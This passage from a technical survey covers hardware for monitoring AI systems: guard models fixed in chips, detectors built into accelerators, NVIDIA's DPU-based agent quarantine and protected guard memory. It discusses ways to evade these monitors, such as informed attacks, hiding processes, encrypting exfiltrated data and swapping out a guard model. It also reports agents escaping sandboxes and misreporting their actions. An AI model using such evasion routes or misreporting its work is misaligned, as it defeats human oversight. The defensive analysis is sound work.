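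For $2.3 million, an operator could rent about 75 H100s for a year, enough to check about 2,300 exchanges per second at peak rate. If the guard model changed every quarter, a year's masks would cost as much as renting 300 H100s for that year. Only a very large service would save money by building its guard model into a chip, though a smaller one might still do so if it placed a high value on the shorter wait.

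Supporters of fixed-weight chips can reply that most updates don't require new fixed weights. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights W unchanged and adds a correction:

new weights = W + A × B

A and B are narrow tables of numbers. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A has 16 columns and B has 16 rows, so together they contain about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. *TOM* (2026) calls LoRA a conceptually ideal match for read-only memory for this reason. The chip can compute the fixed part and then the correction with the same arithmetic units. For an 8-billion-parameter guard, an adapter with 1% as many parameters, stored in 6 bits each, takes up 60 megabytes, which fits in on-chip memory.

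HC1 already supports such adapters, according to Bajic. In *ROMA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a similar chip that stores the base model in read-only memory and the adapter in SRAM. They expect it to run at more than 20,000 tokens per second. Liu and colleagues leave LoRA to future work.

There is good evidence that adapters can update guards on ordinary hardware. *AEGIS* (2024) trains Llama Guard on a new set of safety categories with a rank-16 adapter and 11,000 examples. *AdaptiveGuard* uses a rank-32 adapter to learn new jailbreaks while the guard's original weights stay fixed. *DriftGuard* (2026) repeatedly applies LoRA to a toxic-comment detector as comments change over time. It also retrains the classification head, the final layer that turns the model's internal values into a verdict. A chip for this kind of guard would therefore need to keep that layer in adjustable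 memory too.

There is less evidence for fixed-weight chips, and none of it involves guards. *BitROM* (2025) tested adapters for a model meant for read-only memory. Falcon3-7B gained about 8 points on one benchmark, and 6 bits per adapter weight were enough. But adapters placed only in certain parts of each layer barely changed the results. A designer therefore has to choose well which parts of the chip will accept adapters, because they can't change this later.

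An adapter also can't make the guard larger or replace its basic design. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) notes that any change beyond an adapter requires a new chip. If the operator can rewrite the adapter's memory, an attacker who gains access to it can too. *AI baked into silicon* raises this risk for Taalas's current chip.

It would make more sense to fix a general-purpose model in silicon and put everything specific to the guard in the adapter. An operator could then load different adapters for weapons, privacy and attacks on agents, and replace each one within hours. HC1 would be convenient for testing this because it contains Llama 3.1 8B, the model Meta retrained to make Llama Guard 3. The test would have to show that an adapter on top of HC1's 3-bit and 6-bit weights can match Llama Guard 3's accuracy, and can still match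 it after several rounds of new attacks.

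## Detection circuits built into the accelerator

A guard model on a separate chip works from its own copy of the text and has no access to the served model's activations. Designers can give a detector this access by building it into the accelerator that runs the served model, where it can use each internal value as soon as the chip computes it. Researchers have proposed several such accelerators since 2017, nearly all for image classifiers.

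### Monitors that only listen

Engineers of embedded systems, the computers inside cars, aircraft and machinery, have long put monitors into hardware. They often use an FPGA, a chip whose circuits they can rearrange after manufacture. BusMOP, from the University of Illinois, places monitors on an FPGA attached to a computer's PCI bus, a shared connection between the processor and its devices. The monitors check traffic on the bus against formal rules. RTLola is a language for writing rules about streams of sensor readings, for instance that two altitude sensors on a drone must agree to within a few metres. Its compiler can turn such rules into an FPGA circuit.

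"Zero overhead" here means that the main processor executes no extra instructions, so the program's latency and throughput are the same as they would be without a monitor. The operator still pays for the FPGA and its electricity, and has to deal with false alarms. A monitor that only reads signals also can't stop a command on its way to a motor. To block the command, it would have to sit between the processor and the motor, which would add a delay.

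This approach doesn't carry over directly to neural networks. A useful check may need millions of intermediate values that never leave the accelerator, so the detector has to be inside it.

### How Ptolemy recognises a suspicious image

Most accelerators with built-in detection look for adversarial inputs, which contain small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. For example, a sticker on a stop sign can make a classifier mistake the sign for a yield sign. *Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) detects such images by tracing which neurons (the individual values that each layer outputs) the classifier's answer depends on. When the classifier correctly puts images in the same class, its answers tend to depend on the same neurons. When it calls an altered stop sign a yield sign, its answer usually depends on different neurons than it would for a real yield sign.

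Ptolemy first identifies the important neurons. In its original version, it starts at the last layer, where only the neuron for the predicted class is important. The value of that neuron is a sum of contributions from the layer before. Ptolemy sorts the contributions and keeps the largest ones until their total reaches at least a fixed share, θ, of the neuron's value. Suppose the value is 0.46 and θ is 0.6. The contributions must then reach 0.276. If the largest alone falls short but the two largest add up to 0.3, only the two neurons they come from are important. Ptolemy then repeats this for each important neuron, layer by layer, back to the input.

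An image's activation path consists of the important neurons in all layers. Ptolemy stores the path as a bitmask, a row of bits with a 1 for each important neuron and a 0 for every other neuron. Before deployment, the developer computes the masks of many correctly classified training images and combines the masks in each class with a bitwise OR. The resulting class path has a 1 wherever at least one image's mask has a 1. It hardly changes after about 100 images.

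When a new image arrives, Ptolemy compares its path with the stored path of the predicted class. Both paths are stored as bitmasks. A bitwise AND finds the 1s they share, and Ptolemy calculates the paths' similarity from the number of shared 1s. A random forest of 100 decision trees then uses the similarity to classify the image as adversarial or benign. For AlexNet, an older eight-layer image classifier, this last step takes only about 2,000 operations.

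The method needs classes with clearly different paths. In AlexNet, the paths of ten random classes from ImageNet's 1,000 were 36% similar on average. In ResNet18, a deeper classifier, the average was 61% for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. Gan and colleagues attribute the difference to CIFAR-10 having several classes that resemble each other, such as cats and dogs.

### From 15 times the inference time to 2%

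Most of the overhead comes from finding the path. An accelerator normally adds up the contributions to a neuron and discards them, but Ptolemy's original version has to store them all, with a memory overhead of 9 to 420 times. It also can't start until the classifier has made its prediction. The extra arithmetic for AlexNet is at most about 30%, but finding the path involves sorting, which is harder to divide up than the multiplications that accelerators do in parallel. In software, detection had an overhead of 15.4 times the inference time on AlexNet and 50.7 times on ResNet50.

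Gan and colleagues reduced this overhead by changing the direction of the search. In forward extraction, Ptolemy selects a layer's important neurons as soon as the accelerator finishes that layer, taking those with the largest values. The accelerator computes the next layer at the same time, so much of the detection overlaps with inference.

The design also replaces sorting with fixed thresholds. A small circuit in each arithmetic unit compares every value with the threshold and stores a single bit for later use instead of the full number. The chip therefore doesn't need to sort the values, and it writes much less to memory.

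The accelerator in these tests has 400 arithmetic units. Adding the comparison circuits, 96 kilobytes of memory and a unit that builds the paths increases its area by 5.2%, mostly because of the memory. The table shows time and energy as multiples of those for inference alone, so 1 would mean no overhead.

| Version of Ptolemy | AlexNet, time | AlexNet, energy | ResNet18, time |
|---|---|---|---|
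| Backward, with sorting | 12.3 | 7.7 | 195.4 |
| Backward, with sorting in half of the network | 1.7 | 1.4 | 47.3 |
| Backward, with fixed thresholds | 1.2 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Forward, with fixed thresholds | 1.02 | 1.16 | 2.1 |

The paper's headline figure of 2% applies only to AlexNet. On ResNet18, the same version of Ptolemy more than doubles the running time, because that network is deeper and has a larger proportion of important neurons, so detection takes too long to overlap fully with inference. Even on AlexNet, the forward version uses 16% more energy, because the chip still has to do the detection work.

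The fastest version is less accurate. Gan and colleagues measure accuracy as the probability that a random adversarial image scores as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On AlexNet, the backward version with sorting reached 0.94. The forward version was 0.03 less accurate than EP, an earlier method that also uses activation paths, while the backward versions were up to 0.02 more accurate than EP.

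It is hard to tell how much the new circuits contribute to the improvement. The software overhead of 15.4 is for the original backward procedure, which still takes 12.3 times as long as inference alone on Ptolemy's own hardware. Most of the fall from 12.3 to 1.02 comes from an algorithm that needs less computation, although it relies on the circuits to make its comparisons and to run alongside inference. The software and hardware figures may also use different values of θ and different baselines, so the comparison is rough.

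Another test suggests that the choice of algorithm matters more. Gan and colleagues applied the backward version with sorting to only the last three of AlexNet's eight layers. Accuracy was virtually the same as with all eight, and the running time fell from 12.3 to about 1.1 times that of inference alone. This saved almost as much time as forward extraction, without its loss of accuracy.

A faster accelerator leaves less time in which to hide the detection. With 1,024 arithmetic units instead of 400, the forward version's time overhead on AlexNet rose from 2.1% to 4.4%. Both chips are tiny by data-centre standards. The smaller one does about 200 billion operations per second, a five-thousandth of what an H100 can do. All the times come from a simulator based on a detailed circuit design, so it is not yet known how a manufactured chip would perform, or how the overhead would change on a much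 larger one.

Gan and colleagues also tested informed attacks, in which the attacker knows how the defence works. They altered images until the activations resembled those of a clean image from another class. Ptolemy was less accurate on these images than on ordinary attacks, and its accuracy fell further as the attack covered more layers.

A better informed attack may be possible. An attacker only has to match the bits of the path to deceive Ptolemy, which is easier than matching the activations. Attackers usually construct adversarial images by calculating how a small change to each pixel affects their goal, but this doesn't work directly for bits because they jump from 0 to 1. Gan and colleagues tried several approximations and used the most effective one, but left better searches to future work.

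### Repeating the inference with weights left out

*HASI* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) relies on the fragility of adversarial images. An adversarial image is mislabeled because of a very particular combination of small changes, so disturbing the network is more likely to change its label than that of a clean image.

HASI first runs the classifier normally and records the probability of each class. It then runs the classifier with some of the weights left out and adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities to get a distance. If the first run gives 90% for "stop" and 10% for "yield", and the second gives 50% for each, the distance is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. HASI accepts the image if the distance is small and rejects it if large. For distances in between, it repeats the run with weights left out and uses the average.

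HASI leaves out more weights when the classifier's confidence in the first run is high. This is because an attacker can construct an image that gets its wrong label with very high confidence, and a light disturbance often fails to change such a label. HASI detected 93% of the images altered by one strong attack on VGG16, another image classifier. Feature squeezing, an existing software defence, detected 4%.

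Across all the ordinary attacks, HASI detected 86% of the adversarial images on VGG16 and 88% on ResNet50. Feature squeezing detected 55% and 79% on the same models. But HASI also flagged 6% of clean images, which would be a serious problem in practice. A camera taking 30 pictures per second would produce almost two false alarms every second. If one picture in 10,000 were adversarial, HASI would raise about 700 false alarms for each attack it caught.

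Ordinary accelerators save little time when weights are left out of the second run, because the gaps change position every time. In HASI's accelerator, software picks a random rate for each filter (a group of weights that responds to one kind of pattern) and leaves out that share of the filter's weights, starting with the smallest. It then groups filters that have similar numbers of weights left, so that the arithmetic units finish at about the same time. A bitmask marks the remaining weights, and a circuit uses it to send each of them the right input. The chip never loads the missing weights, which also saves energy.

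On an FPGA prototype, HASI took about twice as long as inference alone for VGG16 and 1.6 times as long for ResNet50. In software on a GPU, it took 14 to 20 times as long according to the paper's abstract, or 6 to 20 times according to its results section. On an ordinary Intel processor, it took only 2.25 to 3 times as long.

Judging by the processor's figures, the GPU comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the new circuits. The GPU's slowdown seems to come mainly from how its software handles missing weights. A GPU could presumably set those weights to zero and repeat the full calculation, which would bring its ratio much closer to the processor's. The new circuits would then save only part of one extra run.

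HASI also adds more overhead than a guard model. Even on ResNet50, it adds about 60% to the running time, whereas an 8-billion-parameter guard adds about 11% to the computation of a 70-billion-parameter served model. *DNNShield* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) reports that a later version has the same detection rates and still takes 1.53 to 2 times as long to run as the unprotected classifier.

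HASI's results against informed attackers depend on how much they are willing to change the image. In the test, the attack minimised

c × (failure to get the wrong label) + β × (distance from a clean image's probabilities) + (size of the change)²

where c and β are constants. A higher β puts more emphasis on making the altered image's class probabilities match those of a real image from the target class.

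| β | Detected, VGG16 | Detected, ResNet50 | Size of the change, VGG16 | Size of the change, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99% | 100% | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | 99% | 100% | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 84% | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 81% | 39% | 41.6 | 47.0 |

The strongest attack cut detection on ResNet50 to 39%, but it changed the images noticeably. Samavatian and colleagues argue that other means could catch such images. A person might catch them, but nobody reviews what a car's camera records before the car reacts. An attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign also isn't trying to make the change invisible.

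### Extra networks and electric currents

*DNNGuard*, by Wang, Hou and colleagues, describes a more flexible accelerator that runs the classifier and a separate detection network at the same time, on different parts of the same chip. This resembles a served model and a guard model sharing a GPU. The operator could replace the detection network by loading new weights, which is much easier than changing a circuit. Samavatian and colleagues object that a separate detection network adds high overhead. A successor, sDNNGuard (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), still runs the networks simultaneously.

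*DeepFense* (Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues, 2017) runs up to 16 detectors on an FPGA. The main type is a copy of the classifier, retrained so that the activations of clean images form a tight cluster for each class at a chosen layer. The copy raises an alarm if a new image's activations lie too far from the centre of the cluster for its predicted class. Training requires only clean images, not examples of attacks. A design tool calculates how many detectors the FPGA can run within given limits on time, energy and memory.

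More detectors stop more attacks but also raise more false alarms. Rouhani and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using attacks designed with full knowledge of the classifier and the detectors. At the stricter of two settings, one detector stopped 46% of the attacks and flagged 6.9% of clean images. Sixteen detectors stopped 84% but flagged 27.6% of clean images, and few applications could reject that many normal inputs. The three earlier defences in the comparison stopped at most 1% of the attacks.

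Sixteen full copies of the classifier would need about 16 times as many operations as the classifier itself, even if they ran in parallel. Gan and colleagues rebuilt DeepFense on their simulated accelerator and found that Ptolemy's forward version had 89% less time overhead than even the DeepFense version with one extra network. But they designed that accelerator for Ptolemy, their own system, and DeepFense might do better on the FPGA its developers designed it for.

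*DetectX* (Moitra and Panda, 2021) detects adversarial images from the electric currents in analog crossbars, which are grids of wires that do arithmetic physically. The inputs are voltages, and each weight is the conductance of a device where two wires cross. The current through a device is the voltage times the conductance, and the currents in each column add up on their own. DetectX sums the sizes of all column currents in the first layer. This total is slightly higher for adversarial images than for clean ones.

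In an ordinary network the difference is too small to be useful. Moitra and Panda therefore retrain the network in two steps, first to increase the difference and then, with the first layer fixed, to recover some of the lost accuracy. The detector then needs little more than adders and a small table that converts the total into a probability. It uses 10 to 25 times less energy than detectors that are themselves neural networks.

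Adding detection lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the system correctly classified and accepted 80.1% of clean images, compared with 87% for the original network. On TinyImagenet, which has 200 classes, the figure fell from 53.5% to 42.2%, and 59% of the faintest attacks still succeeded. These results come from simulations in which every device in the crossbar has exactly the intended conductance. Detection was worse in a separate test with realistic variation between devices.

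Moitra and Panda call DetectX immune to informed attacks because it contains no neural network for an attacker to target. They don't test this, and the argument is weak. The sum of the currents is a simple function of the pixels, so an attacker who knows the weights could calculate how each pixel affects it. The attacker could then look for changes that alter the label while keeping the sum low.

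### Detecting flipped bits in the weights

An attacker can also tamper with the model instead of its input. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that charge leaks from neighbouring cells and flips their bits. The program may belong to another customer on the same cloud server. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya et al., 2026) cites a case in which flipping 13 of 93 million bits reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 classifier from 69.8% to 0.1%. A similar attack on a guard model could disable the monitoring without affecting the served model.

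BARE-AI adds counters to the accelerator that record statistics about each layer's activations, such as the share of values close to zero. A very small neural network compares these statistics with a profile of the intact model. If this network raises an alarm, BARE-AI finds the layers that deviate most and resets any weights far outside their normal range to the layer's average.

BARE-AI's detection accuracy was up to 98% on image classifiers and between 74% and 95% on language models. On image classifiers, it stayed at 93.8% or higher even when attackers knew which statistics BARE-AI uses and tried to keep them normal. Bit flips in the least significant part of a number were harder to detect, at 70 to 75% accuracy, but they do the least damage.

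The repair hardly works for language models. Flipping 100 bits reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, from 67.3% to 22%, and the repair raised it only to 27%. For language models, the alarm is more useful than the repair because an operator could respond to it by reloading the weights from a clean copy.

False alarms are easier to handle with bit flips than with adversarial images. In tests with a few random flips, BARE-AI raised false alarms about 3 to 4% of the time. But a flipped bit stays in memory and can affect every later request, so an operator could wait for three alarms in a row before reloading the weights. If false alarms are independent and occur 4% of the time, an intact model has a 0.0064% chance of triggering a reload on any three given consecutive requests. This approach doesn't work for detecting harmful requests, because the next request may be different.

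Rahaman and colleagues report an overhead of less than 3% in energy, less than 4% in chip area and about 10% in time. With only 20 counters, the time overhead falls to 6.3%, and detection accuracy is still 93.6%. The overhead is the same whether an attacker flips one bit or a hundred, whereas error-correcting memory needs more extra bits for each additional flip it must correct.

These overheads are estimates, not measurements of a manufactured chip. Rahaman and colleagues designed a detailed circuit only for the monitor. For the accelerator, they scaled published measurements of Eyeriss, an older research chip, to a newer manufacturing process and larger classifiers.

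The accuracy and overhead figures also describe different detectors. The accuracy figures come from three larger classifiers running together on a GPU, with software imitating the counters. The overhead figures are for the small neural network that would go on the chip. The paper therefore does not show whether a single system can have both high accuracy and low overhead.

### Applying these designs to language models

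BARE-AI is the only one of these designs with results for language models, and it detects damaged weights, not harmful text. The others would be difficult to adapt because they detect signs that a classifier has made a mistake. When a user asks for help with a weapon, the model may interpret the request correctly, and the operator wants to prevent a correct answer. Jailbreaks are more like adversarial images because their unusual wording is meant to change the model's behaviour, so they might produce unusual activation paths.

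Ptolemy also needs a stored path for each class. A language model's "classes" are the possible next tokens, of which Llama 3.1 has about 128,000. With one bit for each of the 131,072 values that the layers of Llama-3.1-8B output for a token, the paths would take about 2 gigabytes. That is feasible to store, but a common word such as "the" occurs in so many contexts that its path would probably match almost anything. It would make more sense to store one path for harmful exchanges and one for harmless ones. Ptolemy would then be much like an activation probe that reads only one bit per activation.

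HASI's repeated inference would add particularly high overhead. Removing some of the weights changes the served model's intermediate results for every earlier token, so the second run would need its own KV cache. The chip's memory could then hold conversations for only about half as many users.

Linear probes need so little arithmetic that a dedicated circuit would save very little of it, but the circuit could still make the activations easier to reach. Counters like those in BARE-AI sit in the data path, so they would work however the serving engine schedules the model, and the engine wouldn't have to export anything. The probe's weights would have to be in rewritable memory so that the operator could change them along with the served model. For a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, the weights would take up about seven times as much memory as Ptolemy adds to its much smaller accelerator.

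## Enforcing rules from a separate processor

A detection circuit in the accelerator can monitor the served model's internal values, but not what an agent does with the model's output. The agent's commands run on an ordinary processor, and many reach other machines over a network. An operator can check this traffic on a data processing unit (DPU), a processor on a server's network connection that handles traffic, storage and security separately from the main processor. The check then uses no processing time on the chips that run the agent or the model.

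NVIDIA's newest DPU, BlueField-4, is almost a small server. WWT, an IT company that works with NVIDIA, says it has 64 processor cores, 128 gigabytes of memory and 512 gigabytes of storage. The chip also has fixed circuits for tasks such as encryption and applying firewall rules. According to NVIDIA, software on the cores makes the decisions, and the circuits apply them to passing data at up to 800 gigabits per second. DOCA is NVIDIA's software for programming the DPU.

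WWT claims that security software on BlueField has "no overhead". As with monitors on a separate FPGA, this is true only of the processors being monitored. A message that software on the DPU must inspect still has to wait for the inspection.

### From the sandbox to quarantine

On 28 September, NVIDIA (2026) presented the Open Agent Safety Platform, after several AI companies reported that agents had broken out of their test environments. It consists of OpenShell, open-source software that isolates agents on the main processor, and Sentry, which monitors them from BlueField-4. The company announced a fuller design in October. *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (Gibson, 2026) describes it as extending OpenShell to the whole infrastructure.

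OpenShell runs an AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and processes the agent can use. According to NVIDIA (2026), a separate program, the supervisor, checks every outgoing request and controls access to passwords. A third component manages the sandboxes and their policies, and a fourth uses formal verification to check that no policy permits more than the organisation's upper limit. Gulf News reports that OpenShell permits nothing by default. If a programming agent tries to copy a customer's database password to an outside server that isn't on its list of permitted servers, the supervisor refuses the request.

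Sentry is a second barrier in case the agent escapes the sandbox. In NVIDIA's design, the agent runs on a Vera CPU, the company's own main processor, and the server can reach the model only through BlueField-4. NVIDIA (2026) describes a gateway on the DPU, DOCA Tower, that inspects traffic in both directions. It is based on Envoy, an open-source proxy, which is a program that receives and forwards messages.

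Another program on the DPU, DOCA Argus, identifies what is running on the server by copying small parts of the server's main memory and reconstructing the list of active programs from them. According to NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026), its reports include new processes, connections that let an outsider type commands, and a hash of each running program. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program's file.

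Sentry can combine the two kinds of information in one rule. For example, the operator might allow only requests that come from a program with a known hash and go to the model or the code repository. If the escaped agent writes its own program to send the password to another address, the request breaks both parts of the rule because the hash is unknown and the address isn't allowed.

Sentry then quarantines the agent. According to WWT, the DPU can stop the server's network activity after it detects a threat, and can also refuse access to files. Without a path to the model, the agent can't plan further steps. But a script it has already started could keep running on the main processor until OpenShell or the operator stops it.

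### Three claims about speed

NVIDIA claims that its DPUs enforce rules at "line speed", that Sentry can quarantine an agent "within milliseconds", and that BlueField detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than other products. Each claim measures something different.

Line speed means that the DPU applies rules as fast as its network connection can deliver data, which is 800 gigabits per second for BlueField-4. It describes throughput, not how long one message waits. Text needs very little of this capacity. If 10,000 agents each sent a 50,000-token transcript of about 200 kilobytes every second, they would use only 2% of it. Full speed matters more for large files, model weights and KV caches.

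The claim about milliseconds gives an absolute time without a comparison, and it is unclear whether that time starts when the agent breaks a rule or when Sentry detects it. In one millisecond, a program could send 100 megabytes over a connection of this speed, and a command to delete a branch is far smaller. Even a quarantine that takes only a few milliseconds can therefore come too late to stop the first violation. To prevent it, the DPU has to hold the message until it has checked the rule, which makes the check blocking. A quick quarantine is still useful against the next violation, because agents usually take seconds per step.

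The factor of 1,000 comes from a May press release by NVIDIA (2026), which compares BlueField-4 with "existing agentless runtime solutions". "Agentless" here describes security products that don't install a monitoring program on the machine they watch, and has nothing to do with AI agents. NVIDIA doesn't name the products it compared BlueField-4 with or give any detection times, so the factor could mean a drop from 15 minutes to 0.9 seconds or from one second to a millisecond. The comparison also leaves out products that install a program on the machine, which can react to events as they happen.

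There don't seem to be any public independent tests of Sentry yet. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* calls it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect all unwanted activity. A useful test would measure how long messages still get out after a forbidden action on a busy server. It would also count how often Sentry quarantines an agent that has done nothing wrong. A mistaken quarantine would interrupt the whole task, whereas a false alarm in Claude Code's auto mode usually leads to one retry.

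### Matching rules and judging meaning

The simplest rule on a DPU matches the address and port of a connection. NVIDIA says BlueField's circuits can apply such rules even to encrypted traffic, which is plausible because the address has to stay readable for the network to deliver the message. But such a rule can't block an agent from deleting a branch in a shared code repository without also blocking it from uploading new code, because the agent uses the same address for both.

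The DPU has to read the request to distinguish the two. According to the automatically generated summary of NVIDIA's post on Sentry, DOCA Tower terminates TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, so the gateway decrypts each message, checks it and encrypts it again before sending it on. A rule can then recognise a deletion by the format of the request.

Fixed circuits speed up only part of this work. Tetrate's *Doubling Envoy Throughput on NVIDIA BlueField* reports tests of Envoy, the proxy that DOCA Tower is based on, on the older BlueField-3. Tetrate, which sells software built on Envoy, modified the proxy for the test so that the DPU's circuits did the encryption instead of its processor cores. With 5-megabyte messages, one core's throughput rose from 6.6 to 13.6 gigabits per second. With 1-megabyte messages, it rose by 47% if Envoy only passed them on, but by only 11% if a firewall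 also inspected their contents, because the inspection still ran as software on the cores.

Agents also send much smaller messages than these. Tetrate found little gain in throughput below about 500 kilobytes, and even a 50,000-token transcript is only about 200 kilobytes. At that size, the main benefit was that the core did 36% less work for the same number of requests per second.

A rule about the format of a request can't determine whether the user wanted the branch deleted. That depends on the conversation, so a model has to read it. An H100 running an 8-billion-parameter guard model can read about 62,000 tokens per second. At four bytes per token, an 800-gigabit-per-second connection could carry as much text as 400,000 such chips could read. The fact that a DPU can match addresses at line speed therefore doesn't show that it can judge meaning at anything like that rate.

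Sentry can also use AI models to detect unusual behaviour, according to Hardwareluxx. A small guard such as GuardNet, which doesn't need an accelerator, could probably run on the DPU's own cores. An 8-billion-parameter guard would run much better on an accelerator. NVIDIA describes such a setup, in which BlueField sends security data to GPUs for analysis and then enforces the resulting policies. The guard could also run on its own chip. NVIDIA reports that security companies ran models for agent safety up to 20 times faster on its Groq 3 LPX platform than on unspecified "existing systems".

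A DPU can thus enforce a monitor's decision, but reaching that decision takes about as much computation as before. Rules were already the fastest kind of monitor, so moving them to a DPU can hardly shorten a user's wait. The move does free the main processor's cores, which can run more agents if they don't have to encrypt and filter traffic. It doesn't reduce the time that guard models take on accelerators, which accounts for most of the overhead.

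### What the DPU cannot read

Activations normally stay in the accelerator and don't reach the DPU. Argus doesn't give the DPU access to them, because it reads the memory of the server's operating system. The serving software could still send an activation probe's score to the DPU, which could then block an agent's next request if the score was too high. But the DPU would have to rely on that software to report the score correctly, which would make it less independent.

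Much of the traffic between GPUs also bypasses the DPU. WWT says that data on NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs in a rack, doesn't cross a DPU. Traffic on InfiniBand, a network that some data centres use to connect many servers for training, bypasses BlueField-4 too, although Argus can still collect some information about it from the server's memory.

Each group of processors in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 system has 7.2 terabits per second of network capacity, of which only 0.8 goes through the BlueField-4 DPU. The rest goes through four other network chips. For Ethernet traffic between GPU servers, NVIDIA describes a system called Astra that lets the DPU set rules for these chips, which enforce them in their own circuits. NVIDIA says that software on the server can't change the rules. This works for deciding which machines may communicate, but the DPU's gateway can't inspect the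 data because the DPU doesn't receive it.

Encryption can prevent inspection even on the path that the DPU controls. The gateway can decrypt TLS only if the programs on the server accept it as the other end of the connection. If an agent encrypts a file before sending it, the gateway can remove the TLS layer but not the agent's own encryption. The operator could block all messages that the gateway can't read, but this would also stop legitimate transfers of compressed or encrypted files unless other rules allowed them.

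DOCA Vault controls file access by checking requests to open, read or write files. BlueField presents networked storage to the server as a local drive, so each request goes through the DPU before it reaches the storage system. Vault combines the request with information from Argus about the program that made it, then allows or refuses access. An operator could use Vault to let an agent read one project folder but not another, even if the agent has taken control of the server.

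Some of NVIDIA's partners claim more for Vault than this design allows. MinIO, a storage company, announced that it would use Vault to enforce security for S3, a widely used protocol for storing data as objects that programs request over the network. Vault works only with files accessed through the emulated drive, which S3 requests don't use. An agent that downloaded customer records over S3 would bypass Vault, though a network rule could still block the address. DDN and WEKA, two other storage companies, announced support for NVIDIA's design without describing any specific integration. The list of partners in NVIDIA's press release is therefore weak evidence that Vault already works with their products.

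### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

The stronger argument for a separate processor is security. If an agent gains full control of a server, it can stop any monitor running there, change the monitor's rules or delete its logs. NVIDIA notes that some of the agents that broke out of their test environments also misreported what they did, so an operator can't rely on the agent's own account either.

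BlueField has its own operating system, memory and processor cores. According to NVIDIA, it keeps monitoring and enforcing rules even if an attacker controls the server. The network rules should be the hardest to bypass, because the agent has to send its messages through BlueField to reach the model, no matter how much of the server's software it has changed.

Argus is probably easier to deceive. An attacker who controls the operating system can't stop the DPU from reading the server's memory, but can change what is in it. Attackers have long hidden programs by removing them from the operating system's internal list of processes. A monitor that uses such lists to identify active programs might miss a hidden one, unless it also checks the lists against other traces in memory.

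A hostile agent might also take control of the gateway by exploiting a programming error, since the gateway has to process whatever text the agent sends. Simple address rules in fixed circuits have less code for an attacker to exploit, so an operator could use them as a fallback that limits where data can go even if the gateway fails.

Separate hardware also can't correct a bad policy. Gulf News points out that Sentry enforces boundaries people set in advance and can't prevent every harmful action. If the operator gives an agent permission to delete branches, the DPU will let it delete the wrong one. After a quarantine, someone has to decide whether the agent may continue, which takes far longer than a few milliseconds.

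The arrangement also makes the operator more dependent on one supplier. Hardwareluxx notes that NVIDIA provides the hardware that both runs and monitors the agents. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* adds that Sentry requires supported hardware, while developers can extend OpenShell to other companies' processors, such as Intel's. An operator without hardware that supports Sentry can therefore still use the OpenShell sandbox, but would need a different product for the second barrier.

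### The cost of protecting a guard model

A DPU can protect its own rules, but a guard model on a GPU still depends on the server that loads its weights and sends it text. Someone who controlled that server could replace the guard model with one that allows everything.

Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The main processor and the GPU isolate a program and its data from the rest of the server, including the operating system. They also produce a signed statement of which software they have loaded, so the operator can ignore verdicts from any guard that lacks a valid statement.

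On an H100, most of the overhead in this mode comes from encrypting data that moves between the main processor and the GPU. The GPU does its calculations at the normal speed. The overhead therefore depends on how much data a guard has to move for each check.

Tetrate's figure of 6.6 gigabits per second for one core gives a rough idea of the difference this makes. A thousand token IDs take up about 4 kilobytes, which a core could encrypt in 5 microseconds, while the 8-billion-parameter guard needs 16 milliseconds to read them. But if the operator moves a 6.6-gigabyte KV cache to main memory while an agent waits for a tool, encrypting it at that rate takes 8 seconds, whereas deleting and rebuilding it would take about one. A server's main processor may well encrypt faster, especially if it uses several cores. These estimates also leave out the fixed time needed to start each transfer, which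 matters most for guards that check many short texts.

An attacker might also tamper with the memory next to an accelerator. *SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to protect that memory. The accelerator encrypts each block of data and stores it with a check value calculated using a secret key. If someone changes the block, the check value no longer matches.

The check values slow the accelerator down, because an 8-byte value for every 64-byte block makes the chip read 12.5% more data. An attacker could still replace a block and its check value with older copies, which remain valid together. To prevent this, the chip gives each block a version number that changes with every write. A scheme modelled on Intel's SGX also stores these numbers in the unprotected memory, so the chip has to verify them with a tree of further check values. Another scheme, MGX, avoids this by computing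 the version numbers on the chip, which is possible because a neural network reads and writes its memory in a predictable order.

SeDA combines the check values of all the blocks in a layer into one, so the chip can keep one value per layer in its own memory instead of fetching one for every block. Each block's check value also depends on the block's position, so an attacker can't swap two blocks without changing the combined value.

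Xuan and colleagues simulated two accelerators, one modelled on Google's first TPU and one on a Samsung phone chip. The table shows how much protection slowed them, averaged over 13 neural networks.

| Scheme | Block size | Server chip | Phone chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX | 64 bytes | 22.0% | 21.1% |
| MGX | 64 bytes | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| SGX | 512 bytes | 8.5% | 5.8% |
| MGX | 512 bytes | 4.3% | 2.9% |
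| SeDA | varies by layer | under 1% | almost none |

These results may not carry over to current accelerators. The simulated server chip has a memory bandwidth of 20 gigabytes per second, less than a hundredth of an H100's. The networks include AlexNet and other small, older models, and none of them generates long texts with a growing KV cache. A guard's weights don't change between requests, so a single check value per layer works for them, but the chip would have to update the cache's check values with every new token.

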